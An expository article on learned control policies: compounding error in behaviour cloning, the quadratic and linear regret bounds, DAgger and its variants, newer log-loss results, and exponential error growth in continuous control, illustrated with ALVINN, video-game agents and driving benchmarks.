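# Unpredictable learned policies and the delayed consequences of seemingly safe actions

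## Policies, horizons and two ways a learned agent can go wrong

A learned agent is a machine or program that chooses its actions by a rule fitted to data or experience rather than written by an engineer. Some self-driving cars, game-playing programs and robot arms work this way. The rule is called the agent's policy. It is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers (its parameters) that turns what the agent observes into an action. Engineers often test a policy as they test other learned systems, by measuring how often its output is right on examples like those used in training. This test can miss two kinds of harm. The policy may act badly in situations that its training did not cover, and an action that does no damage when the agent takes it may lead to a position where the agent can no longer prevent damage.

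### A car that steers from camera images

In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built a road-following network for a converted Chevrolet van. The network, described in *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989), took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and readings from a laser range finder. It passed these through 29 intermediate units to 45 output units, each standing for a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right. The van steered in the direction of the most active output unit. It drove a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, in sunny autumn weather.

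The standard vocabulary fits this van well. Its state at a given moment is everything about van and road that bears on what happens next: position in the lane, heading, speed, the bend ahead, the grip of the tyres. The camera shows only part of that, and the policy works from the part it shows. The action is the steering direction. Once the van has acted, it is in a new state, the camera delivers a new image, and the cycle repeats. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes the resulting sequence of states and actions, the trajectory, as

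$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T)$$

where $T$, the horizon, is the number of steps in the run. Horizons get long quickly. Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reports a later version that processed 25 images a second and drove at up to 20 miles per hour. Half a mile at that speed takes 90 seconds, or about 2,250 steering decisions.

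Pomerleau trained the original network on 1,200 artificial road images. A generator with nearly 200 adjustable settings (road width, curvature, shadows, camera position and so on) produced them, and each came with the steering direction that would bring the van to the centre of the road. This is supervised learning: the training procedure compares the network's answer with the recorded one and changes the parameters so as to shrink the difference. When the recorded answers are the actions of an expert, such as a human driver, and nobody collects further data, the method goes by the name of behaviour cloning. Given $M$ recorded pairs of a state $s_j$ and an action $a_j$, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average error

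$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j,\ \pi_\theta(s_j)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(s_j)$ is the policy's action in state $s_j$, and $\ell$ measures how much this action differs from the recorded one. For steering, a common choice of $\ell$ is the squared difference between the two angles. The sum covers only recorded situations, so training does not directly constrain what the network does in any others.

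The training distribution is the range of situations in the training data and how often each occurs. A situation that occurs there rarely or never is off-distribution. Pomerleau encountered this problem twice. First, the generator's roads were less curved than the test road, and the network became what he called "confused" at a sharp curve. He then switched to recording a human driver, which cut training to about five minutes but caused a less obvious problem. A good driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings had no examples of getting back to it. The 1989 report had already noted that the network needed to be shown recovery from mistakes as well as accurate driving. To add such examples, Pomerleau used software to shift each camera image sideways, seven times to each side in steps of 25 centimetres, and adjusted the steering direction to match. Each real image thus produced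 14 artificial ones, showing the road as seen from a van that was out of position.

Reinforcement learning does without recorded answers. Nobody gives the learner the right steering angle. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward (a car might earn +1 for each step spent in its lane), and training makes actions more probable when high totals tend to follow them. The total from step $t$ onward is the return,

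$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

in which the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a car that earned +1 at every step for ever would have a return of 10. The value function $v_\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ if the agent keeps to policy $\pi$. Many algorithms estimate it as they go, because it shows whether an action has put the agent in a better or a worse position.

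Unlike behaviour cloning, a reinforcement learner makes its own mistakes during training and so gathers data on what follows them. But the data still come only from states its trials reached, and trials are hard to run on a real road. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, warn that exploration can be costly or unsafe, and they suggest reinforcement learning for tasks where samples are easy to collect, such as those with a good simulator. Even a good simulator leaves some things out. The same textbook calls it impractical to collect demonstrations covering every state a robot might encounter.

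### When an action decides the next observation

A policy runs in closed loop, meaning that its actions affect its next input. If a driving policy steers two degrees too far left, the next image shows the road from a slightly wrong angle. If that view is off-distribution, the next action is more likely to be wrong too, and the error may grow over the run (compounding error). An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because labeling a cat as a dog doesn't change which photograph it receives next.

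An accurate imitator can therefore be a poor driver. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a study in a widely used driving simulator, calls low error on held-out expert data "necessary but not sufficient evidence" of driving ability. Low error may not even be necessary. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) reports on models that control a robot arm moving chess pieces. In simulation, with 100 demonstrations to learn from, error on held-out demonstrations was lowest after about 2,000 training updates, when the success rate in closed-loop trials was zero. Over the rest of training, the error more than doubled while the success rate rose to 10%.

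The gap is also wide in current driving models. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on ordinary turns at junctions. The usual benchmark, NAVSIM, gives a model one frame from a recorded human drive and scores the four-second plan it returns. Four of the six have NAVSIM results, and their plans for turns succeed in 86–95% of cases. Gao and colleagues then let the models drive in simulators reconstructed from real driving logs, so that each model's actions determined what it saw next. The six passed 36% of the turns on average, under a more lenient rule, and the best result by any model on any simulator was 68%. Replays of the human drives passed 88–100%.

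Some of that difference could come from the change of scenes and imagery, but a narrower comparison within one simulator points the same way. When a model named garage planned from positions the human driver had reached, its planned path left a one-metre corridor around the human's path on 2–3% of the frames inside a junction. This rose to 12% when the model planned from positions it had reached by its own driving.

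### A wrong action, and a harmless one that leads to harm

Off-distribution error is the more familiar of the two risks. The policy receives an observation unlike those in its training data, and the action it returns is itself a mistake that a competent controller would not have made in the same state. For example, a driving network trained on gentle bends comes to a hairpin and holds the wheel nearly straight. Similarly, a Go program faces an arrangement of stones that rarely arose in its training games and plays a move that loses a winning position.

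The other risk is delayed harm from an action that seems safe at first. An action is locally safe if it causes no harm at the step when the agent takes it or at the next step. It may still lead to a dead end, a state that is not yet harmful but from which every possible course of action ends in harm. For example, a car may enter a blind bend at a speed that harms nobody at the time, when a lorry beyond the bend is already too close to avoid by braking or swerving. A chess player may capture an undefended pawn and lose nothing on that move or the next, but every line of play from then on ends with that player being checkmated.

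Either problem can occur without the other. A policy that steers wrongly on an empty airfield has made an off-distribution error, but a recoverable one, because a competent controller could return to normal operation with little harm. The blind bend, on the other hand, may be familiar. Perhaps every driver in the recordings took it at the same speed, on days when the road was clear. A policy that copied them perfectly would take it at that speed too, and more recordings of the same kind would not change its behavior.

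The two failures need different checks. Comparing the policy's action with an expert's, state by state, can expose an off-distribution error if a tester thinks to sample the state where it occurs. In the blind bend, the policy's actions match the expert's perfectly, so a tester has to trace their consequences forward and work out what the car could still do when the lorry comes into view.

### What "unpredictable" means

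A policy can be unpredictable without being random. A network with fixed parameters, run without deliberate sampling, returns the same steering angle whenever it receives the same image. But an observer cannot tell from good measured performance on the training distribution what the policy will do outside that distribution.

In their turning experiments, Gao and colleagues got exactly the same drive when they re-ran a stored one through their test apparatus without changing anything. But in the simulator where they started each turn from eight slightly different positions, most models had mixed results on 23–41% of the turns, passing from some starts and failing from others. For one model the share was 69%. The car's heading on the approach was little help in predicting failure. Ten metres before the junction, four runs in five were heading within two degrees of the runs that went on to pass,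 but two in five of that group failed.

They also rotated the car on the spot by four degrees at the entrance to turns that a model had passed. Each of the three models then failed between a fifth and a third of these turns, but only when the car was rotated in one particular direction. That direction was toward the inside of the turn for two models and toward the outside for the third, a difference that benchmark scores don't show.

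Larger changes in conditions can reduce a policy's performance more. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) notes that policies are typically trained on one road surface from one initial state, and appear highly reliable when tested under those same conditions. Across 1,152 simulated trials designed independently of the training set-up, the acceptance rate fell to 16.9%. Some of that fall may reflect stricter criteria, because acceptance also depended on whether the car was in a recoverable state when the controller handed it back.

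Policies do not always fail off-distribution. After a few minutes of training with a human driver, Pomerleau's network steered along stretches of road it had not been trained on, in a wide variety of weather. Such success is as hard to predict from the training score as failure is.

### Two separate problems on a 2016 list

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists both concerns among five research problems about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour from machine learning systems. Three of the five arise because the designer's objective is wrong or impractical to evaluate often. The other two, robustness to distributional shift and safe exploration, concern harm that can occur even when the objective is right. The paper illustrates them with an imaginary cleaning robot. Distributional shift occurs if the robot moves from offices to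 a factory floor, where what it has learned might be dangerous. For safe exploration, it should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

On distributional shift, the paper warns of "silent and unpredictable bad decisions". It says that a system trained on one distribution and used on another should often perform well, and should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a human. The researchers had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings give wrong answers to noisy ones with high confidence.

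In discussing safe exploration, they warned that a badly chosen action might destroy the agent or trap it in states it cannot leave. This is close to the dead end, but the paper treats it as a hazard of learning by trial and error. The danger is broader, because a policy that has finished learning and no longer explores can also drive into the blind bend.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues reviewed a remedy that applies to both cases. Given a model of the environment and a policy that engineers already trust, the agent may take only actions from which the trusted policy could recover. A helicopter may then dive towards the ground, alarming as that looks, as long as it can still pull out in time. The same restriction would stop the car from entering the bend, even though the move looks ordinary, if the model includes the lorry. Amodei and colleagues observed that, in practice, projects often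 relied on a cruder, hard-coded rule, such as climbing whenever the helicopter comes too close to the ground. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance.

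## How small errors add up when actions decide what comes next

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that, in the worst case, compounding errors make the performance gap between a behaviour-cloned policy and the expert it imitates grow with the square of the horizon.

### Why the cost can grow with the square of the horizon

Suppose that each step of a run has a cost between 0 and 1. In driving, 1 might stand for a step spent off the road. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ over $T$ steps, and $\pi^*$ for the expert. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learned policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. A test on held-out expert data estimates this number. Then

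$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, it visits states the expert would also visit, so $\varepsilon$ applies to them. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in $T$ steps is therefore at most $T\varepsilon$. After that, the learner may be in states that nobody recorded, where $\varepsilon$ doesn't limit how often it errs. At worst, it incurs the maximum loss at every step, for a total of at most $T$. Multiplying the two bounds gives $T^2\varepsilon$.

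A toy model makes the growth visible. At each step the policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$. The mistake costs 1, and so does every later step, because the car is now in a ditch. Step $t$ is free only if the policy has made no mistake in the first $t$ steps, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. The expected total cost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big] = T - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\big)}{\varepsilon}$$

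and as long as $T\varepsilon$ is small, this is close to $T^2\varepsilon/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$ it comes to about 4.9. If the car returned to the road immediately after each mistake, so that a mistake cost one step, the total would be 0.1.

| Steps in the run ($T$) | Each mistake costs one step | Every step from the first mistake on costs 1 | Upper bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
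| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 2,250 | 2.25 | 1,356 | 5,063 |

Doubling the run from 100 steps to 200 nearly quadruples the cost in the ditch model. The run in the last row is as long as Pomerleau's half mile at 20 miles per hour. Over that distance, the car would spend about 60% of its steps in the ditch, even though it agrees with the expert in 99.9% of the expert's states. The growth must eventually slow, because a run's cost can't exceed $T$. In the last row, the bound is more than twice this maximum, so it is uninformative.

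The ditch model reaches only about half the bound, because the first mistake comes, on average, about halfway through the runs that contain one. A policy can reach the full bound if its mistakes are concentrated at the first step. Suppose it errs with probability 0.1 at that step, out of 100, and never errs at any other state the expert visits. Its average error rate is still 0.001, but a tenth of its runs are lost from the start, so its expected cost is 10. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes an earlier example with the same arithmetic, in which the learner's cost is $(1-\varepsilon T)J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$. Nobody can therefore prove a better bound without further assumptions.

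They also cite an example by Kääriäinen from sequence prediction, where a system predicts each output from the one before. In training the system receives the correct previous output, but in use it has to rely on its own, much as a language model continues a text that it has partly written itself. The formula for the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

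which gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 outputs when $\varepsilon = 0.001$. This is close to the figure for the ditch, although here a second slip can cancel the first. For small $\varepsilon$ the slips are so rare that the second one usually comes too late to help.

### What it costs to undo a mistake

Real mistakes are often less serious than driving into a ditch. A driver who drifts towards the verge can usually steer back within a second or two. Ross and colleagues account for this in a second theorem, which treats the severity of a mistake as a separate quantity.

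Imagine that the learner chooses one action, $a$, in state $s$ at step $t$, and that the expert then takes over for the rest of the run. Compare the expected cost with that of a run in which the expert makes the choice at $s$ as well. The number $u$ is an upper limit on the difference, for every action and every state that the learner can reach:

$$Q^{\pi^*}_{T-t+1}(s,a) - Q^{\pi^*}_{T-t+1}(s,\pi^*) \le u$$

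Here $Q^{\pi^*}_{T-t+1}$ is the expected cost of the remaining $T-t+1$ steps when the expert controls all of them after the current one. The theorem also measures the error rate differently. In this case $\varepsilon$ is the learner's rate of disagreement with the expert on the states that the learner itself visits. Under these definitions,

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

The proof starts with a run that the learner controls throughout. The expert then takes over the last step, then the last two, and so on until the expert controls the whole run. Neighbouring runs in this series differ only in who acts at one step. If the learner and expert would choose the same action there, the cost does not change; otherwise, it changes by at most $u$. The expected change is therefore at most $u$ times the probability of disagreement at that step. Over all $T$ steps, these probabilities add up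 to $T\varepsilon$.

The quantity $u$ therefore measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, if the expert needs at most five steps to correct any mistake, the extra cost is at most 0.5. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, the limit is 10, the same as the quadratic bound. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, $u$ is at most 1, because there are no further disagreements once the expert takes over.

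Ross and colleagues also show that $u$ stays small, however long the run is, if the effect of a wrong action fades, so that after a few steps the expert is back among the states it would have visited anyway. If the effect fades exponentially at rate $\delta$, then $u$ is of the order of $1/(1-e^{-\delta})$. For example, a rate of 0.1 per step gives a value of around ten.

But $u$ can be as large as $T$. If an action leads to a state from which even the expert cannot recover, the loss accumulates until the end, and $uT\varepsilon$ becomes $T^2\varepsilon$ again. More training data may lower $\varepsilon$, but $u$ depends on the task and on the expert's skill at recovery. Because $u$ is a worst case over all the states the learner can reach, one cliff edge on an otherwise safe road is enough to make it large, even if the policy seldom drives near it.

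Both bounds compare the learner with the expert and don't measure how well the expert acts. In the blind bend example, $J(\pi^*)$ already includes the crash, so a policy that copies the drivers perfectly has no extra cost.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

A low error rate in the states the learner itself reaches is a stronger requirement than a low error rate in the expert's states, and expert recordings alone are not enough to check whether a policy meets it. Pomerleau used shifted camera images to represent states he guessed the van might get into. Another option is to let the policy drive and observe which states it reaches.

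Ross and Bagnell had already proposed two methods of this kind. The first trains a separate policy for each step of the run, each on the states to which the earlier policies lead. For Pomerleau's half mile that would mean 2,250 policies, trained one after another. The second method, SMILe, builds up a mixture of policies and picks one of them at random at each step, so the controller sometimes acts on a bad one. Ross and colleagues wanted a single policy without the random choice, and their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

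1. The expert performs the task, and the first policy learns from the recording, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The current policy performs the task. Its mistakes stand, and they lead it to states that the expert would not have visited.
3. For each state in this new run, the expert supplies the action that it would have taken there.
4. These pairs of states and expert actions join all the data from earlier rounds, and a new policy learns from the whole collection.
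5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds. At the end, the engineers keep the policy that does best in validation.

In step 3 the expert's answers serve only as training data, and the car goes where the learner steers it. The expert may control a share of the actions in step 2, which can keep poor early policies from filling the data set with states that a better policy would never visit. That share must shrink towards zero on average, so that the data come to reflect what the learner does alone.

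The analysis borrows from online learning, the study of systems that must keep choosing while new data arrive. A method has "no regret" if its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. DAgger qualifies when the loss function is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), since each round's policy is the best fit to everything collected so far. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to $uT$. In that case at least one of the policies satisfies

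$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $\varepsilon_N$ is the average error of the best single policy over the states from all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ stands for a constant that does not grow with the horizon.

This guarantee has several limits. If no available policy can match the expert in the states the learner reaches, $\varepsilon_N$ remains large however many rounds there are. The formula also assumes unlimited data in each round. With a fixed number of runs per round, the proof needs on the order of $u^2T^2$ rounds, although Ross and colleagues expected that a finer analysis could reduce this. And training a deep network is not, in general, a strongly convex problem. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that the bounds do not guarantee performance with finite data.

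### A kart that fell off and a plumber who got stuck

Ross and colleagues ran their main experiments on two video games, using policies much smaller than today's. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a human expert steered a kart at fixed speed around a track that floats in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. After a fall, the game put it back in the middle of the track. Five times a second, the learner computed a steering value as a weighted sum of the pixels' colour values in a game image reduced to 25 by 19 pixels. The methods ran for 20 rounds of one lap each, and each lap supplied about 1,000 examples.

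Training the cloned policy on more expert laps did not reduce its falls. The laps were nearly all alike and showed little recovery from the edge of the track. SMILe's mixture still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell after five rounds and did not fall at all after 15. With about 1,000 steps per lap, the finite-data theorem would require on the order of a million rounds or more, but it covers the worst case, and this track was far from that.

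The expert in Super Mario Bros. was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, so it could calculate exactly what each future action would lead to. The learner received only 27,152 yes-or-no features, which described a grid of 22 by 22 cells around Mario over the last four images, along with the last six actions. Five times a second, four linear classifiers determined whether to press left, right, jump and speed. Each round supplied 5,000 examples from randomly generated stages, and the score was the average distance Mario covered before he died, ran out of time or finished. A full stage was about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

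Here too, the cloned policy stopped improving as expert data accumulated. Mario often stood pressed against an obstacle and did not jump. The planner had always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings did not show what to do right in front of one. DAgger's policies got stuck in the same position in early rounds, but DAgger recorded that the planner would jump there and trained later policies on that data. Its policies reached an average of 2,980 when the learner controlled every run after the first round, and 3,030 when the planner kept a share of control that halved with each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that a little help from the planner in the early rounds freed Mario from obstacles and so made the data more varied.

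Mario's mistake in getting stuck is small as measured by $u$, because the planner could correct it with one jump. But the cloned policy had never learned that jump, so it lost the rest of the stage. A recoverable mistake can therefore still ruin a run if the policy in control has not learned how to recover.

In a third experiment, the feedback was much weaker. The task was to read handwritten words letter by letter, with the previous prediction as one of the inputs. A classifier that treated each letter separately got 82% of them right. With the previous letter as an input, ordinary supervised training reached 83.6% and DAgger 85.5%. DAgger gained little, and Ross and colleagues point out that the system's output influenced only a small part of its next input, as the image of the next letter was the same regardless of the previous prediction.

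### What the extra answers cost

In a game, falling off the track wastes a few seconds. Letting a half-trained policy drive a real car puts the car and everyone near it at risk from the mistakes that DAgger is meant to collect. DAgger is therefore easier to use where mistakes can be easily undone than where a policy's behaviour after a mistake matters most.

Human experts also find the work awkward. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate and corrections hard to give. In a variant called HG-DAgger, a human supervisor decides when to take over, stepping in when the system enters an unsafe state and returning control once it is safe again. Other variants request help only when the policy is uncertain, which saves labour, but the estimate of uncertainty may be wrong in unfamiliar states. An older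 alternative, DART, adds noise to the expert's demonstrations so that the recordings include small deviations and their corrections. As with Pomerleau's shifted images, the learner's errors have to be anticipated.

The benefit of DAgger also depends on the expert it queries. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares several computer planners as experts for decisions with an uncertain future. DAgger lowered average costs with all of them, but the improvement over plain imitation was substantial mainly when the expert had full information and marginal when it did not. With one of the planners that lacked full information, a deterministic one, training took more than twice as long.

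### When plain imitation avoids the penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the quadratic bound, a standard argument against behaviour cloning for more than a decade, is too pessimistic for an important class of cases. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, where the policy assigns a probability to each possible action and the loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the action $a_t$ that the expert took. Many neural networks that choose from a list of options already train on this loss.

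Added up over a run, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t) = -\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

and the product on the right is the probability that the policy would choose all of the expert's actions in turn. Training therefore looks for the policy under which the recorded runs, each taken as a whole, are most probable. The natural unit of error becomes the run, and the horizon need not enter when one counts runs.

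A simplified case shows how. Suppose that the expert and all candidate policies are deterministic, that there are $|\Pi|$ candidates with the expert among them, and that the engineers have $n$ recorded runs. Consider a bad candidate, one that would disagree with the expert somewhere in a run with probability greater than $p$. The chance that none of the $n$ recordings exposes it is at most $(1-p)^n$, which is less than $e^{-pn}$. The chance that any bad candidate escapes is thus at most $|\Pi|e^{-pn}$. If this is to be no more than $\delta$, it is enough that

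$$p = \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidate policies, 1,000 recorded runs and $\delta = 0.05$, $p$ is about 0.017. So with 95% confidence, any candidate that fits all the recordings departs from the expert in at most 1.7% of runs, however many steps a run has.

This argument needs all three conditions in the result of Foster and colleagues. The class of candidates must contain the expert, since otherwise it may contain no policy that fits the recordings. The policy must use the same parameters at every step. If engineers chose a separate policy from a million candidates for each of 100 steps, there would be a million to the hundredth power combinations. The logarithm of that number is 100 times the logarithm of a million, so $p$ comes out above 1 and the guarantee is empty. The total reward must also be bounded, since a run that goes wrong can lose all of it. If a run earns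 at most 1, say for arriving, the loss in the example is at most 0.017 at any horizon. If each step can earn 1, the loss grows in proportion to $T$, which is still much slower than growth in proportion to $T^2$.

These results are consistent with Ross and Bagnell's. Ross and Bagnell worked out the most harm a given error rate per step could do, while Foster and colleagues worked out how often a policy trained on a given number of recorded runs would depart from the expert at all. An error rate of 0.001 per step can mean failure in a tenth of all 100-step runs, but a policy trained on enough data under Foster and colleagues' conditions does better.

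They tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and on BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, by varying the horizon and the number of expert runs. In Walker2d the gap between the learner's reward and the expert's did not depend on the horizon. In BeamRider it shrank slightly as the horizon grew. These results show that a cloned policy need not get worse with every added step, although two simulated tasks are not enough to establish how often the conditions hold elsewhere.

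In the 2010 driving game, a weighted sum of 475 coloured pixels probably could not reproduce a human driver's steering, and in the Mario game, the planner used information that the learner did not have. So neither learner's class of policies is likely to have contained its expert, and neither learner used the logarithmic loss. Their failure to improve with more expert data is therefore consistent with both theories.

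The newer guarantee also doesn't imply that a cloned policy can recover after leaving the expert's path. It only limits how often the policy leaves that path under the conditions of the recordings. If a worn tyre or a new road surface pushes the car off the path, the policy has not learned how to return, just as the cloned Mario had not.

### Later results for discrete actions

Later work has examined what happens when these conditions fail. Real experts seldom belong exactly to the learner's class of policies, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) gives a sharp analysis of that case. It measures the mismatch between learner and expert over whole runs, using a standard distance between probability distributions (the squared Hellinger distance). Some terms in its bound shrink as the number of recorded runs grows. Another term does not, and it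 equals the mismatch of the best available policy multiplied by roughly $T\log W$, where $W$ limits how far apart the expert's and the candidates' probabilities for the same action can be. The bound therefore still depends on the horizon when the network cannot represent part of the expert's behaviour. This factor is much smaller than the $W^T$ that a cruder analysis would give, but a small mismatch can still matter over a long run.

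Experts who act partly at random also make the task harder. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) restates the rates for total cost when the policy class $\Pi$ contains the expert. With horizon $T$ and $n$ recorded runs, the bound scales as $T\log|\Pi|/n$ for a deterministic expert and $T\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$ for a random one. Halving the first bound takes twice as many runs, and halving the second takes four times as many. Both bounds grow linearly with the horizon.

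Foster and colleagues proved that, without extra assumptions about the class of policies, interactive methods such as DAgger, which ask the expert for further answers, cannot improve on cloning with the logarithmic loss. The subtitle of *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) is "Provably Beating Behavior Cloning". Both claims can be true because the negative result concerns the worst case, and interaction may still help in tasks with more favourable structure. The two bounds of Ross and colleagues suggest looking at tasks in which an expert can easily undo a mistake but the learner has never seen how.

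All these results count disagreements with the expert, so they suit actions chosen from a list, such as the buttons on a game controller. A learned steering angle will almost never match the expert's exactly, so nearly every step would count as a mistake. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* notes that neither such a count nor the logarithmic loss is adequate when a deterministic expert chooses continuous actions in a deterministic system. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves limits for continuous actions that longer demonstrations do not remove, and small errors in this setting can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

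## Why errors can grow exponentially in continuous control

A car that follows a learned policy is seldom exactly where the expert would have put it. Let $e_t$ be its distance from the expert's position at step $t$. Suppose that the existing distance changes by a factor $a$ at every step, and that the policy's latest steering error adds a further $\delta$:

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + \delta$$

If the car starts in the right place, its distance after $T$ steps is

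$$e_T = \delta\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{T-1}) = \delta\,\frac{a^T-1}{a-1}$$

(the last form requires that $a$ is not 1). With $\delta = 0.01$, or one centimetre if distances are in metres, this gives:

| Steps | $a = 0.9$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

After ten steps the three cars are still within ten centimetres of one another, so a short test would show little difference between them. After 100 steps the first has settled ten centimetres from the expert's position, and the third would be more than a kilometre away if nothing had stopped it. A better policy helps the third car very little. Halving $\delta$ halves its distance from the expert, but the distance returns to its previous value after seven or eight more steps.

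### Stability, with and without feedback

The factor $a$ depends on both the car and the policy. Let $x_t$ be the car's offset from the middle of the lane and $u_t$ the steering correction, and suppose that

$$x_{t+1} = A\,x_t + u_t$$

If all the corrections are fixed in advance, the car runs in open loop, and any difference between two runs is multiplied by $A$ at each step. If the policy sets each correction from the current offset, $u_t = k\,x_t$, the car runs in closed loop and the factor becomes $a = A + k$. The system is stable if differences shrink, which happens when the factor is between −1 and 1.

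Feedback can make an unstable system stable. With $A = 1.1$ and $k = -0.3$, the factor falls to 0.8. Feedback can also make a stable system unstable. A car with $A = 0.9$ would drift back to the middle on its own, but a policy with $k = -2$ steers so hard against every offset that the factor becomes −1.1, and the car swings from side to side, further each time.

For systems with many dimensions, control theorists use a more general condition, exponential incremental input-to-state stability. Run the same system twice, with different starting states and different actions. The condition holds if there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1 such that

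$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^t\|x_1-x'_1\| + C\sum_{k=1}^{t}\rho^{t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

so that the effect of every difference, in the start or in an action, fades exponentially. If the two runs start together and their actions never differ by more than $\delta$, their states never differ by more than $C\delta/(1-\rho)$. With $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$ this is the limit of 0.1 in the table.

In the second theorem of Ross and colleagues, the expert takes over after a wrong action, and similar fading keeps the effect of the mistake small. Here the learned policy stays in control, so whether a deviation fades depends on how that policy reacts to it. If the learned policy keeps the system stable, its error in use is at most a constant times its training error, however long the run. But expert recordings may not be enough to identify which policies do this.

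### Two systems that produce the same demonstrations

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this difficulty can arise even when the system and the expert both look harmless. They constructed a family of imitation problems in which every system is stable both in open loop and under its expert's control. The experts are deterministic and smooth. The learner receives $n$ expert runs but has no model of how the system responds to actions.

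Some method can bring the training error, the average difference from the expert's actions in the expert's own states, down to the order of $\varepsilon_n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. The execution error is the extra cost, compared with the expert, when the learned policy runs the system itself. For any method that returns a "simple" policy, at least one problem in the family has an execution error of at least a constant times

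$$\min\left\{1.05^{\,T}\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{L^2M}\right\}$$

A policy is simple in this sense if its action depends only on the current state, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any randomness it adds is the same everywhere. The constants $L$ and $M$ limit how fast the average action can change with the state and how sharply it can curve. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 11 after 50 steps, 130 after 100 and 17,000 after 200, and the bound stops growing only when it reaches the second term. In a version of the problem where $\varepsilon_n$ falls in proportion to $1/n$, keeping the bound constant takes twice as many demonstrations for every 14 extra steps. The result applies to reinforcement learning from the same recordings as well as to cloning, because it depends only on the kind of policy learned.

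The core of the proof is a pair of systems with two state variables, $x$ and $y$, and two actions, $u$ and $v$. For one choice of the construction's parameter, the first system is

$$x' = 1.2x + 0.3y + u, \qquad y' = -0.3x + 0.6y + v$$

and the second is

$$x' = -0.95x + 0.3y + u, \qquad y' = 0.6y + v$$

where a prime marks the value at the next step. Both are stable if left alone. Each has its own expert, which brings $x$ to zero in one step and lets $y$ shrink.

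Suppose that the demonstrations all start with $x = 0$. Both experts then play $u = -0.3y$ and $v = 0$. In both systems $x$ stays at zero and $y$ falls to 0.6 of its value at each step, so the recordings are identical. An imitator that fits them must also play $-0.3y$ when $x = 0$, but the recordings don't show how to respond when $x$ is not zero. Close to the origin, a smooth policy is nearly linear, so its first action is roughly $u = kx - 0.3y$ for some number $k$. In the first system, $x$ is then multiplied by $1.2 + k$ at each step and shrinks only if $k$ lies between −2.2 and −0.2. In the second, it is multiplied by $k - 0.95$ and shrinks only if $k$ lies between −0.05 and 1.95. These ranges don't overlap, so every such imitator destabilises at least one of the systems. The best compromise, $k = -0.125$, makes any deviation in $x$ grow by 7.5% per step in both systems, so a deviation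 of 0.001 exceeds 1 within 100 steps.

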